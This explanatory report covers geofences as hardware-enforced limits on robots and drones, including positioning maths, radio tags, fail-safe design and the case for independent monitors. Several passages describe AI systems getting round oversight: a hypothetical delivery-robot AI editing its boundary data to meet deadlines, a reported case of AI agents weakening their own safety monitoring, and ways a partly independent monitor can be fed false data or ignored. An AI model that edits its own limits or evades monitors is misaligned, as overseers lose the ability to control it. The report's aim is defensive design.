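# Geofencing as a hardware-enforced limit on robots and autonomous systems

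## What a geofence is and what enforcing it in hardware means

A geofence is a boundary, defined by coordinates or radio signals, that triggers a response when a machine nears or crosses it. Drone makers use geofences to keep aircraft away from airports and prisons. Driverless shuttle operators use them to keep each vehicle inside the area where it has been tested. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) studies how to stop road vehicles at such a boundary. It distinguishes geofencing, which limits where a vehicle may operate, from lane keeping and collision avoidance, which govern how it moves along its route.

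On a typical commercial drone, the geofence is software running on the same computer that steers the drone. This is cheap, and it works as long as the computer does. It is much less reliable if the computer is faulty, if an intruder has taken it over, or if the AI model running on it issues commands that would take the drone across the boundary. Moving the geofence into hardware that the main computer cannot alter is meant to protect against these failures. How much protection this adds depends on what the geofence consists of and which parts of it are moved into that hardware.

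### The four parts

In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a NASA presentation on drones ("unmanned aircraft systems"), Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues call a geofence system conceptually simple: it has to load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations and act to avoid them. Those steps need a position fix, boundary data, a decision and an action on the machine. A delivery robot that carries restaurant meals along sidewalks can illustrate all four parts. Suppose its operator allows it to work in one neighbourhood but wants it to stay out of a school yard and off a railway crossing.

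The position fix is an estimate of where the robot is, together with its margin of error. Outdoors, it mostly comes from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. The error matters because a robot whose fix puts it two metres inside the boundary, give or take three, may already be outside.

Boundary data are the stored coordinates and rules that define where each zone lies and what applies there. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) notes that a drone's database can hold permitted hours and height limits alongside the coordinates. Someone has to survey the ground first. In Arlington, Virginia, the company Avride sent out at least one delivery robot to map streets and sidewalks within a two-mile radius, as Egitto reported in *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks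 of Arlington* (2026). Vagal and colleagues describe two errors in drawing a boundary. One larger than the restricted site bars the machine from places it is allowed to use, and one that is too small lets it in where it should not be.

A stay-in zone is an area the machine may not leave, and a stay-out zone is an area it may not enter. The example robot has one stay-in zone with two stay-out zones inside it. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) describes the same layout for Safeguard, NASA's add-on geofence for drones. Unmapped ground lies outside the stay-in zone, so the robot may not go there. But the robot is still free to drive into an unmapped hazard inside the stay-in zone, because no stay-out zone covers it.

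On 15 June 2026, DoorDash's delivery robot Dot rolled into a police operation over a possible weapons incident in Chandler, Arizona, and stayed there until a technician hauled it away in a truck, as Prada recounted in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (2026). The street was presumably within Dot's service area. The police cordon was in effect a new stay-out zone, and no geofence, however it was built, could have enforced it unless somebody had sent its outline to the robot. Yu and Scheidegger include emergency scenes among the uses for "dynamic" fences, which are temporary zones that a vehicle can receive by radio.

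The decision compares the fix with the boundary data. For a zone stored as a polygon, the simplest test draws a line outward from the robot's position and counts the edges it crosses: an odd number means inside. This detects a breach only once it has happened. Yu and Scheidegger therefore work with a signed distance $d(p)$, the distance from position $p$ to the nearest edge, positive inside the stay-in zone and negative outside, so that a controller can react while the number is still shrinking. It has to react at the buffer, the distance inside the boundary at which the machine must begin to respond. A rough version is

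$$b = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vt + e$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ the deceleration under braking, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $e$ the position error. The first term is the stopping distance that PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, gives as the least margin for a multicopter, with more on top for wind, delay and uncertain position. Take made-up but plausible figures for the delivery robot: 1.5 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, half a second of delay, three metres of error. The buffer comes to about 4.9 metres, and the position error accounts for more than half of it.

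The last part of a geofence is the action it takes. A fence that only sends an alert leaves the response to a person or to the planning software, and Yu and Scheidegger call this kind passive. An active fence brakes or steers by itself. Slowing falls between the two because the machine keeps moving, but under a lower speed limit, which also shortens its stopping distance. A fence can also stop the machine entirely. PX4, for example, lets drone owners choose no action, a warning, hovering, flying home, landing or shutting the aircraft down. Its standard fence acts only after the drone has crossed it, so the manual advises owners who have a line the drone must not cross to set a second boundary further in, with a milder response.

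### Where the limit sits

These parts can sit in quite different places. For each place it helps to ask who or what could change the limit there.

The most distant place to enforce a geofence is a remote server or a phone app. The operator's computers follow the robot's reported position and send a command to halt, which always depends on something in the vehicle to carry it out. Serve Robotics, which runs sidewalk delivery robots, mentions a remote pause or stop in its safety material, according to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*. Staff can redraw a remote limit within minutes, which would be useful around a police cordon, but so can anyone who gains access to their accounts. If the limit is set in an app, the phone's owner also has some control over it. A dropped connection removes the limit unless the robot halts whenever the link drops. In the designs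 that Yu and Scheidegger consider acceptable, an outside service may only request a stop, and only an onboard controller commands the brakes and steering.

The next place to put the limit is the robot's main software. Dill and colleagues observe that the usual drone geofence shares its sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. Stevens and Atkins (2016) raise the same problem in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*. Many parties could change a limit stored here: the developer through an update, the owner through the settings, an intruder who gets into the computer, and the driving AI if it has permission to write to the relevant files. On a drone running PX4, the owner chooses the response to a breach, can in most cases override it by switching flight mode, and must disable a separate block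 before a breach can shut the aircraft down. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, one stored number determines whether the most drastic response, terminating the flight, happens at all. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* explains that with most values, the system only prints a message calling for flight termination and leaves the control surfaces alone. This is sensible for test flights, but it means that anyone who can change the number can turn termination off.

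An independent monitor, such as Safeguard, is a small separate computer that checks the machine against its limits and can trigger a stop. Process plants have long worked this way, with one control system to run the plant and a separate safety system to shut it down when the first has failed, as Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through* describes. With this design, the limit can be changed by whoever writes the monitor's program, whoever loads its boundary data, and anyone who can open the case. The main software can no longer change it, provided no data line lets it write to the monitor. The monitor's effect also depends on where its output goes. Dill and colleagues name three possible receivers: the remote pilot, the autopilot, and relays that cut the power. Of these, only the relays will stop a drone whose autopilot ignores the signal.

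The last place is the power or brake circuit, for instance a relay in the motor supply or a brake that springs shut when its current stops. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016), a design study for a drone that produces brief weightlessness, describes a planned termination system that would cut motor power as soon as the drone left a "critical volume", the largest region from which an unpowered drone would still come down inside the geofence. Changing a circuit generally takes a person with tools. But a relay holds no map, so something else, usually a monitor, has to trigger it. The circuit is therefore better thought of as one part of a geofence, the last to act, than as a complete geofence.

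### Safe state and fail-safe

Cutting the power helps only if the machine is safe without it. The safe state is the condition a machine enters when it must stop, such as parked, landed or unpowered. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, roughly defines a fail-safe machine as one that reaches or keeps that state when something breaks. For a geofence, this means that a lost signal or a fault must lead to the safe state. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" when a wire broke. A delivery robot can do the same with a relay that stays closed only while the monitor keeps sending an all-clear, so the motors lose power if the monitor fails.

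Which state is safe depends on the machine and where it is. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, from the oil-drilling industry, gives two warnings that also apply to robots. Some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process, as with a hovering drone. And a state that is safe in one respect may increase the danger in another. For example, a delivery robot designed to halt when it loses its signal may halt in the middle of a railway crossing. Where no stopped state is safe, engineers need what IEEE's *Failure state* calls a fail-operational design, which keeps working through redundant parts.

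The Chandler incident is a mild real example. Police officers were ordering DoorDash's robot to leave, but it stopped and waited, which was the company's safe state for it. Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw, reported that DoorDash said the robot "behaved as designed."

### A matter of degree

A limit is hardware-enforced when it is enforced by a component that can stop the machine and that the machine's main software can neither change nor bypass. Few geofences meet this definition completely, and the word "hardware" tends to obscure how much they still depend on code. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a monitor for an autonomous aircraft that may not leave a four-cornered area. The monitor is a program that reads latitude, longitude, height and speed, and uses fixed numbers to define what counts as close to the boundary. Anyone who altered those numbers would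 change when the monitor reacts, without changing the hardware.

Three versions of the delivery robot show how a monitor can be only partly independent of the main computer. In the first, the monitor has its own processor but gets its position fix from the main computer, which can carry the robot over the line while reporting that it is still inside. In the second, the monitor has its own receiver but gets its boundary data through the main computer, which could pass on a false boundary. In the third, the monitor has its own receiver and boundary data, but its output is only a request that the main computer can ignore. All three could be sold as hardware geofencing, but none would keep the robot inside the boundary if the main computer went wrong in the way described.

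A monitor that no software can reach may still be broken, so independence does not guarantee reliability. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, describes a protection system in which programmable electronics command relays to remove power from a motor, with a second switch-off in case the first fails. It still calls the design "not completely fail-safe", because there is only a certain probability that the system will be available when needed.

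### Four sources of trouble

Yu and Scheidegger sort the causes of boundary violations into human factors, automation faults and security events. For judging enforcement, a more useful split is accidental faults, users who want to get past the limit, outside attackers, and the AI controlling the robot. A component can work well against one of these and be useless against another, so evidence that it handles faults should not count as evidence that it stops attackers.

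An honest fault is one that nobody intended, such as a drifting position fix, an old map, a crashed program or a worn brake. If the delivery robot's main computer freezes with the wheels turning, a geofence running on that computer stops working too, but an independent monitor can still cut the power. If a clerk has entered the school yard's coordinates wrongly, every level of enforcement will enforce the wrong line. Some faults cause trouble without the robot ever reaching the boundary. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk at the end of August 2026 after what the company called a deployment error made several of them reroute at once. The robots were just leaving their station, most likely well inside their permitted area.

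Users cross limits on purpose or without knowing that the limits exist. Dill and colleagues list both among the reasons drones enter prohibited areas, and cite 15 intrusions that complicated aerial firefighting in the United States during the 2014–2015 wildfire seasons. A person who doesn't know about the boundary may need only a warning. A delivery robot's dispatcher, however, might deliberately send it across the boundary to reach a paying customer one street beyond. The dispatcher has legitimate access to the system, and if that includes the boundary data, moving the geofence into sealed hardware achieves very little.

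An outside attacker may target the commands, the planned route or the position fix. Jamming drowns out positioning signals so the receiver can't get a fix, while spoofing feeds it false signals so it reports the wrong position. A spoofed delivery robot can leave its neighbourhood while every fix places it inside, and a monitor with its own satellite receiver may be fooled along with the main computer. Jamming would make a fail-safe robot halt, which could be the attacker's aim. NIST, the American standards institute, notes in its glossary entry for *fail safe* that a failure can be safe in the sense of preventing damage and "still might cause a security compromise".

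The AI driving the robot is the least familiar of the four. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a test aircraft setup in which a neural network flies and a separate system hands control to a human safety pilot when the aircraft exceeds set limits, with a geofence as a further safeguard. The safety system only has to measure what the aircraft does, so it works even if nobody understands the network. If the network merely flies badly, the problem is much like an accidental fault. A more general AI model on the delivery robot, able to plan and to write to the robot's own files, could cause a different problem. It might edit the boundary data in order to deliver on time. A geofence in the main software would not prevent this unless something denied the model access to it. An independent monitor might prevent it, as long as the model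 cannot write to the monitor, supply its position fix, or persuade the dispatcher to enlarge the zone.

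## How satellite and radio-tag boundaries work

Satellite positioning gives coordinates that software can compare with a map. Radio tags and buried wires mark the place itself, so they don't need coordinates. With either method, how well the boundary works depends heavily on what the machine does when it receives no signal.

### From travel times to a position

A GPS satellite constantly broadcasts its position and the time each signal left. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A University of Southern Queensland textbook gives the formula as $R = c\,\Delta t$, where $c$ is 299,792,458 metres per second. The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so a signal from directly overhead takes roughly 67 milliseconds to arrive. Each distance places the receiver on a sphere centred on that satellite,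 as Dobrushkin describes in *Global Positioning System*. Three spheres generally meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space.

So three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap quartz one, and an error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres. The satellites carry atomic clocks that ground stations keep in step, which means that the receiver's own clock error adds the same amount to every distance it measures at a given moment. The receiver can therefore treat that error as a fourth unknown, next to its three coordinates, and solve for it with a fourth satellite. Engineers call the uncorrected distance a pseudorange. For satellite $i$ at the known position $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ it is

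$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x_i - x)^2 + (y_i - y)^2 + (z_i - z)^2} + c\,\delta t + \varepsilon_i$$

where $(x, y, z)$ is the receiver's position, $\delta t$ is how far its clock runs ahead and $\varepsilon_i$ collects the remaining errors. Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, state the task in these terms: find the coordinates and the clock offset from at least four pseudoranges.

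Removing the clock error is easier to understand in one dimension, where two transmitters are enough. Suppose a robot is on a straight road 1,000 metres long with a transmitter at each end. It measures 700 metres to the first and 900 to the second, which adds up to 600 metres more than the length of the road. The clock error affects both measurements equally, so each is 300 metres too long. The robot is therefore 400 metres from the first transmitter, and its clock is one microsecond fast.

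In three dimensions the square root prevents such a direct solution, so the receiver starts from a guess. It works out what the pseudoranges would be if the guess were right, and compares them with what it measured. For small corrections, each mismatch gives a linear equation,

$$\Delta\rho_i \approx -\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \Delta\mathbf{r} + c\,\Delta\delta t$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction to the satellite, $\Delta\mathbf{r}$ the correction to the position and $\Delta\delta t$ the correction to the clock. (Moving a metre towards a satellite shortens its range by a metre, while moving sideways barely changes it.) The receiver solves the equations, shifts its guess and repeats until the corrections become negligible. With more than four satellites it picks the position that fits all of them best. The extra satellites also provide a check: four equations in four unknowns normally have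 an exact solution even if one of the measurements is badly wrong, while a fifth satellite would leave a mismatch.

*The Navigation Solution*, from a Penn State course, uses the term autonomous positioning for a satellite receiver that works alone, without a link to a station at a known point. Such a receiver can usually use several countries' satellites, but regulators don't always allow it. *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations* (Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) studied phones as stand-ins for a planned class of radio transmitters that must not transmit inside certain zones. American certification guidance bars these transmitters from using the Russian and Chinese satellite systems for geofencing. Those systems supplied a median of 43 per cent of the satellites in the phones' position fixes.

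### Accuracy under open sky

The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* distinguishes the accuracy of the signal from the accuracy a user gets. The government promises that the signal's average range error will be at most 2.0 metres, 95 per cent of the time. The user's accuracy also depends on the receiver, the atmosphere, anything blocking the sky and the positions of the satellites. If the satellites are bunched together in one part of the sky, their equations are nearly the same, and small range errors lead to large position errors.

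The multiplier for this effect is called dilution of precision. Copple (2026), in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Performance Quarterly Report 2 (April to June 2026)*, written for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives the figures behind the American standard's 95 per cent threshold of 15 metres. A range error of 3.6 metres (one standard deviation) times a horizontal dilution of 2.1 is about 7.5 metres, which is doubled to get the threshold.

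Measured results are usually much better than this. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) lists errors at 26 fixed stations from July to September 2025. For 95 per cent of the time, the horizontal error stayed within 1.64 metres in Minneapolis, the most accurate station, and within 7.93 metres in Honolulu, the least accurate. It stayed under 4 metres at 22 stations. The other four are the southernmost, probably because the upper atmosphere disturbs signals more at low latitudes. Height was less accurate than horizontal position at 24 of the 26 stations, which matters for drones with a height limit. The British figures for April to June 2026 are under 5 metres horizontally and under 12 vertically, though Copple took nearly all the data from a single receiver in Nottingham.

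These stations have good antennas that never move. For phones, *GPS Accuracy* gives a typical error radius of 4.9 metres under open sky and says accuracy is worse near buildings, bridges and trees. Palathinkal and colleagues recorded a median error of about 4 metres on a campus path 15 metres from the nearest building, but this was the phone's own estimate, and the actual error should exceed it about a third of the time. Dual-frequency receivers and correction services can reduce the error to a few centimetres in real time.

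The 95 per cent figure is a poor safety margin for a geofence. Errors exceed it 5 per cent of the time, or 72 minutes a day, and because satellite errors drift slowly, those minutes can come in long stretches. The FAA also lists the error that each station stayed within 99.99 per cent of the time: 6.17 metres in Minneapolis and 17.77 metres in Honolulu. The delivery robot from the previous section needed a buffer of 4.9 metres, assuming a position error of 3 metres. The buffer grows to 8 metres with the Minneapolis figure and nearly 20 metres with the Honolulu figure, which is wider than many streets.

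### Testing whether a point is inside

Testing a position fix against a circular zone takes one comparison, because the machine is inside if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. But circles fit most real places badly, so many geofences use polygons.

Suppose the delivery robot's stay-in zone has five corners, in metres east and north of its depot: A (0, 0), B (400, 0), C (400, 300), D (200, 100) and E (0, 300). The zone is a rectangle with a V-shaped notch in its northern side, occupied by a rail yard. The software tests two position fixes, P at (100, 150) and Q at (200, 150). P is inside the zone, in its western arm, and Q is outside it, in the notch.

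For ray casting, the odd-or-even test described earlier, the software can draw its line due east from the fix. An edge from $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_2, y_2)$ can only count if one end lies north of the line and the other does not. It meets the line at

$$x_c = x_1 + (y - y_1)\,\frac{x_2 - x_1}{y_2 - y_1}$$

and the software counts it if $x_c$ is east of the fix. For the edge from D to E this gives $200 + 50 \times (-200)/200 = 150$. The edge from C to D meets the line at 250, the edge from B to C at 400 and the edge from E to A at 0. From P, three of these crossings lie to the east, an odd number, so P is inside. From Q there are only two, at 250 and 400, so Q is outside.

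A line that passes through a corner can be miscounted. A line due east from (50, 100) runs exactly through D, and code that counts that corner once would get an even total and the wrong answer. The rule about the two ends prevents this error. Both edges at D have one end north of the line and one end on it, so both count, and with the edge from B to C the total is three.

The winding-number test counts how many times the boundary goes around the fix, P. An observer standing at P would turn to follow someone walking the whole boundary from A back to A. Anticlockwise turns count as positive and clockwise turns as negative. The fix is inside the boundary if the turns add up to a full circle and outside if they cancel out.

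| Edge | Meets the line north = 150 at | Direction | Turn seen from P | Turn seen from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | – | – | +97.1° | +106.3° |
| B to C | 400 | northward | +53.1° | +73.7° |
| C to D | 250 | southward | −53.1° | −126.9° |
| D to E | 150 | northward | +150.3° | −126.9° |
| E to A | 0 | southward | +112.6° | +73.7° |
| Total | | | 360° | 0° |

Angles are slow to compute, so programs usually get the same number from the crossings. They add one for each northward edge east of the fix and subtract one for each southward edge there. This gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for P and 1 − 1 = 0 for Q.

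Ray casting and the winding-number test agree for any boundary that doesn't cross itself. They can disagree when a hand-drawn boundary crosses itself and goes around part of the ground twice. Ray casting counts an even number of crossings there and returns "outside", while the winding number is two, which means "inside". In a stay-out zone, ray casting would leave an accidental hole in the forbidden area. The simplest remedy is to reject boundaries that cross themselves before they are loaded onto a machine.

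Neither test gives the distance to the nearest edge, which for P is about 35 metres. The software has to calculate this distance separately. It uses metres rather than degrees because a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles.

The computation also takes time. Vagal and colleagues measured an average of about 0.27 seconds to detect a violation on a drone built around a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, compared with 0.006 seconds in their simulator. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about four metres in that time, so the buffer has to allow for the delay. Most of the delay probably came from the rest of the program, since the basic polygon test needs only a few operations per edge.

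### Radio tags

An RFID reader identifies nearby tags by radio. A passive tag has no battery. It draws power from the reader's signal and sends data back by changing how much of that signal it absorbs or reflects. An active tag has its own battery and transmitter, so it works over longer distances, but only until the battery runs down. The typical ranges below are approximate and vary a good deal with the antenna, the permitted power and whatever the tag is attached to.

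| Frequency | Tag | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| 125–134 kHz | passive | a few centimetres to half a metre |
| 13.56 MHz | passive | a few centimetres to a metre |
| 860–960 MHz | passive | a few metres, up to about ten |
| 433 MHz or 2.4 GHz | active | tens of metres to a hundred or more |

The two lowest bands use a magnetic field, which fades very quickly with distance. Their short range is useful when a tag has to mark an exact spot. Passive tags at 860–960 MHz reach further, but metal and water interfere with them more.

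A geofence can use tags in two ways. In the first, the vehicle carries the reader and the tags are fixed in place, for instance in a warehouse floor. When the vehicle passes over a tag, it reads a number and looks up what the number means, so the decision is made on board. If the reader can detect a tag along 40 centimetres of its path, it has only about 0.27 seconds to read it on a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, and 0.08 seconds on a forklift moving at 5 metres per second. Trains use a similar arrangement, with transponders on the track.

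A radio-tag boundary can also have the tag reader fixed at a gate and the tag on the vehicle. The reader identifies each vehicle that arrives, but the gate still needs a way to stop it, such as a barrier or a radio command. A barrier works even if the vehicle's computer is faulty or hostile, provided the vehicle can't break through it or drive around it.

A tag read shows only that the reader and the tag were close together at one moment. It gives no position between tags, so a closed boundary needs a tag or reader at every possible crossing. A walled yard with three gates needs three tags or three readers. On open ground, the robot could cross anywhere, so tags have to line the whole perimeter, which is about 1,570 metres in the example zone. If the robot's reader can detect a tag up to 25 centimetres to either side, the tags can be at most half a metre apart, and the zone needs more than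 3,100 of them. Tags with a range of five metres would reduce this to about 160, but the robot might then react anywhere within five metres of the line.

If a robot tracks whether it is inside the boundary by counting tag crossings, one missed read will give it the wrong answer until something corrects it. A satellite receiver calculates its position afresh with every fix, so one bad fix doesn't necessarily affect the next. Placing an inner and an outer tag at each crossing helps because the order of the reads shows which way the robot was going.

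### Buried wires

The owner buries a wire all the way around the area, so it covers every point where a machine could cross. A transmitter sends a weak alternating current through the wire, creating a magnetic field that a small coil in the machine can detect. Richard Peck patented a pet fence in 1973. In the buried-wire version, a receiver on the dog's collar sounds a warning tone as the dog nears the wire and gives a mild electric shock if the dog keeps going.

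Many supermarkets use a similar system to keep shopping carts from leaving the car park. One wheel contains a receiver and a brake that locks the wheel when the cart crosses the wire at the edge. This is one of the simplest hardware-enforced limits, since a cart has no main software that could interfere with the brake.

In both uses, the wire marks only a line. An excited dog that runs across it gets a brief shock and is then free, and the prospect of another shock discourages it from coming home.

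The magnetic field around a buried loop of wire points one way inside the loop and the opposite way outside. A robot lawnmower programmed with the pattern of the wire's current can therefore tell which side it is on, as long as the signal is strong enough. The main drawback of a wire is that moving the boundary means digging. This is one reason some newer mowers, and the collars farmers use to contain cattle, rely on satellite positions instead. A farmer can redraw a pasture in an app, but the boundary is less precise than a wire.

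### "Forbidden here" and "permitted here"

If someone cuts the wire or the transmitter loses power, the cart can roll out of the car park, because its wheel locks only when it detects the signal. The same failure stops the mower, even in the middle of the lawn, because it runs only while it detects the signal.

The permission signal is the fail-safe option, and it also makes faults easier to notice. A transmitter that works 99.9 per cent of the time is off for nearly nine hours a year. If the machine needs a permission signal to move, it stands still for those hours and its owner looks for the cause. With a prohibition signal, the machine keeps running as usual, and unless somebody monitors the transmitter, the first sign of a fault may be that the machine has crossed the boundary.

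A permission signal does not suit every device. Some pet fences use a central transmitter instead of a wire, and the collar reacts when the dog goes beyond a certain radius. A collar that treated any missing signal as a breach would shock a dog in the middle of the garden during a power cut. A mower that loses its signal can safely stop and wait. For shopping carts, a prohibition signal probably makes commercial sense, since losing a cart now and then costs a store less than stranding customers with locked wheels.

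A robot's software determines how it responds to satellite signals, sometimes in a single line. One rule is "stop if the fix is outside the zone", and another is "stop unless a recent fix is inside the zone". The two rules behave identically while position fixes keep arriving. If a tunnel or jamming interrupts the fixes, a robot with the first rule keeps driving, while a robot with the second halts. A buyer comparing two robots with the same receiver and map could easily miss this difference.

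If a robot's list of stay-out zones fails to load, its software can't distinguish the empty list from an absence of restrictions. If a list of stay-in zones fails to load, the robot has nowhere it is allowed to go, which is inconvenient but safe for most ground robots.

American radio rules contain both approaches. Palathinkal and colleagues describe one class of transmitter in the 6 GHz band that must get a grant from a coordination system before it can operate. The planned geofenced class would instead check a stored list of exclusion zones, without continuous contact with that system. This is in effect a prohibition scheme rather than a permission scheme, so it depends more heavily on the device having a correct position and a current list. Geofenced devices would also transmit at lower power, which limits the interference if the position is wrong or the list is out of date.

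Radio links often drop out briefly, so a permission signal has to stay valid for a short time before it expires. If the delivery robot may continue for two seconds after the last valid signal, it can travel another three metres, and its buffer has to grow from 4.9 to 7.9 metres. A shorter limit reduces the buffer but causes more needless stops. Tags can also grant permission that expires, after a set distance instead of a set time. Suppose tags stand every 20 metres along a route and each one allows the robot to travel another 25. If the robot misses a tag, it stops within five metres of where the tag should have been, provided it measures distance by its wheels and the wheels don't slip. The area doesn't need a full ring of tags, because a robot that leaves the route soon runs out of permission.

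Permission signals need better protection against forgery than prohibition signals do, because a false permission can release a machine that should stop, while a false prohibition can only halt it. Someone must also be able to withhold permission. A store owns its carts and a delivery company controls its robots, but an airport has no control over the drones that strangers fly nearby. Unless the law or the manufacturer makes those drones require a permission signal, the airport can only announce that they are forbidden and rely on their receivers and maps to work.

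## The case for putting the boundary in separate hardware

People who want geofences in separate hardware argue that we should be able to trust a machine's boundary without trusting the program that steers it. This argument is older than AI-driven robots and comes from computer security, where engineers wanted to let people run their own programs on a shared computer without giving them access to everyone else's files.

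### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's view that the commercial systems of the day could not do this safely. The panel worried most about a legitimate user with hostile intentions, who could write a program that modified the operating system and switched off the controls meant to contain the program.

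The panel's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements. The monitor must check every attempt, because a program that can skip the check is in effect part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise no one has reason to believe it works.

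A Honeywell computer of the time fell short on all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but mostly suspended this check while the operating system was running, even when it was acting on a user's behalf. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, it was far too large to check, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and test teams had broken into it several times. Anderson also found little reassurance in a failed break-in attempt, since it shows only that one team found no way in.

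On a delivery robot, the AI model that does the driving takes the place of the hostile user, and the thing to protect is the power supply to the wheels. A geofence suits this treatment unusually well because the decision is so simple. With the distance to the boundary $d(p)$ and the buffer $b$ defined earlier, the monitor keeps the motors powered only while

$$d(p) > b \quad \text{and} \quad \tau < T$$

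where $\tau$ is the age of the last position fix and $T$ is the greatest age allowed. If engineers calculate $b$ from the robot's top speed, it is a constant and the monitor doesn't even need a speed reading. Add the polygon test and the whole decision probably fits in a few hundred lines of code, although the receiver that supplies the fix contains a good deal more. A program that recognises children in camera images is much harder to check completely.

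A limit stored on the computer that the AI controls fails the requirement about tampering, because the model may be able to edit it or switch it off. Withholding the permissions it would need is hard, because an AI agent is useful only if it has broad privileges, and it could misuse those same privileges (Ma and Forzani, 2026). *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, their paper, calls for enforcement below any layer that the AI can reach.

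Writing the limit into the model's instructions is weaker still. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, explains that the model receives such a rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, so the text can override the rule. A security check therefore has to be outside the model, and it must also cover every path to the action.

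None of this strictly requires a second computer. Anderson's panel expected to build its monitor into the shared machine, with help from the hardware, and recommended evaluating physically separate machines only as an alternative. A separate computer adds more when one has less trust in the barriers between programs on a shared machine. Operating systems are still large, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one that lets it past those barriers. A monitor that accepts no data from the main computer gives the model much less to attack.

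Recent experience gives some support to this distrust of software limits. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports robotics researchers' warning that safeguards designed for chatbots are not sufficient once the same models control robots. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring after taking routine coding instructions as permission, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The incidents are relevant to robots mainly because a model may remove a safeguard without a hostile aim. OpenAI thought over-persistence was a possible cause but had no satisfying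 explanation.

The robotics researchers recommend explicit rules for the models, checks at several stages and training on safety data. They do not conclude that a hardware cut-off is the solution. In their view, shutting down at preset limits was often enough when robots worked in predictable places.

### Geofenced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took the hardware argument much further in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposing devices that check every sensitive action against a formal specification before allowing it. Each device's design would come with a mathematical proof that it does this correctly. One example is an aircraft that will not fly into buildings. Proof is attractive because it holds however clever the adversary is, since even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". Critics dispute how much anyone can prove about a physical machine.

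The paper's list of possible applications includes two sentences on "Geofenced AI". The hardware would have built-in rules about where it may operate, and its own GPS module, built to the same standard, would measure its location. The main stated purpose is non-proliferation, which suggests that the proposal was meant for the chips that run AI models at least as much as for vehicles. Elsewhere, the paper applies the same kind of hardware to drones and robots.

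On the delivery robot, the positioning module would presumably cryptographically sign each fix. The enforcing hardware would check the signature and compare the fix with its rules before releasing power to the motors. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a second set of rules in secure hardware to govern changes to the first. These might require a vote, for instance, so the dispatcher who wants to reach a customer one street beyond the boundary could not move it alone. A related proposal in the same list would make AI hardware depend on a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. The tokens would act as a permission signal, like the one that keeps a robot mower running, and whoever issues them could shut the machine down by withholding them.

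In 2023 much of this was speculative, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that some components did not exist. Manufacturers already sold chips that protect secret keys, and programmers had proved properties of a small operating system called seL4, with enormous effort. But no one had a practical way to prove things about hardware such as locks and motors. Nor could anyone prove that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering, or that its sensor readings were true. Their proposal also depended on AI that could verify software automatically, which is a smaller obstacle now that AI has become far better at finding proofs. That progress does not by itself solve the sensor problem, because a proof about a receiver's circuits does not show that the signals reaching it are genuine.

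Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) have since built a prototype of a similar design, which *Governable AI* explains using a self-driving car. A separate controller sits between the AI and the steering, motors and brakes. A small rule module on this controller checks every command and either allows it, corrects it or replaces it with a safe alternative. If the AI commands too sharp a turn, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted one. The people responsible for the rules sign them on an offline computer that can stay switched off between uses, and the module rejects any rule without a valid signature.

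A geofence could be one of these rules, provided the safe alternative is to brake. If the module only discarded commands at the boundary, a robot already rolling towards it might keep rolling.

Wang and colleagues say that, given their assumptions, the design holds even against an AI of unlimited intelligence. But the controller's operating system reserves the motor and brake connections for the rule module, so it has to be trustworthy too, and it is probably much larger than the module. To protect it, they use a chip that verifies the operating system's signature at startup. This proves that the software is the approved version, but that version could still have flaws, which is why Anderson insisted on a small monitor.

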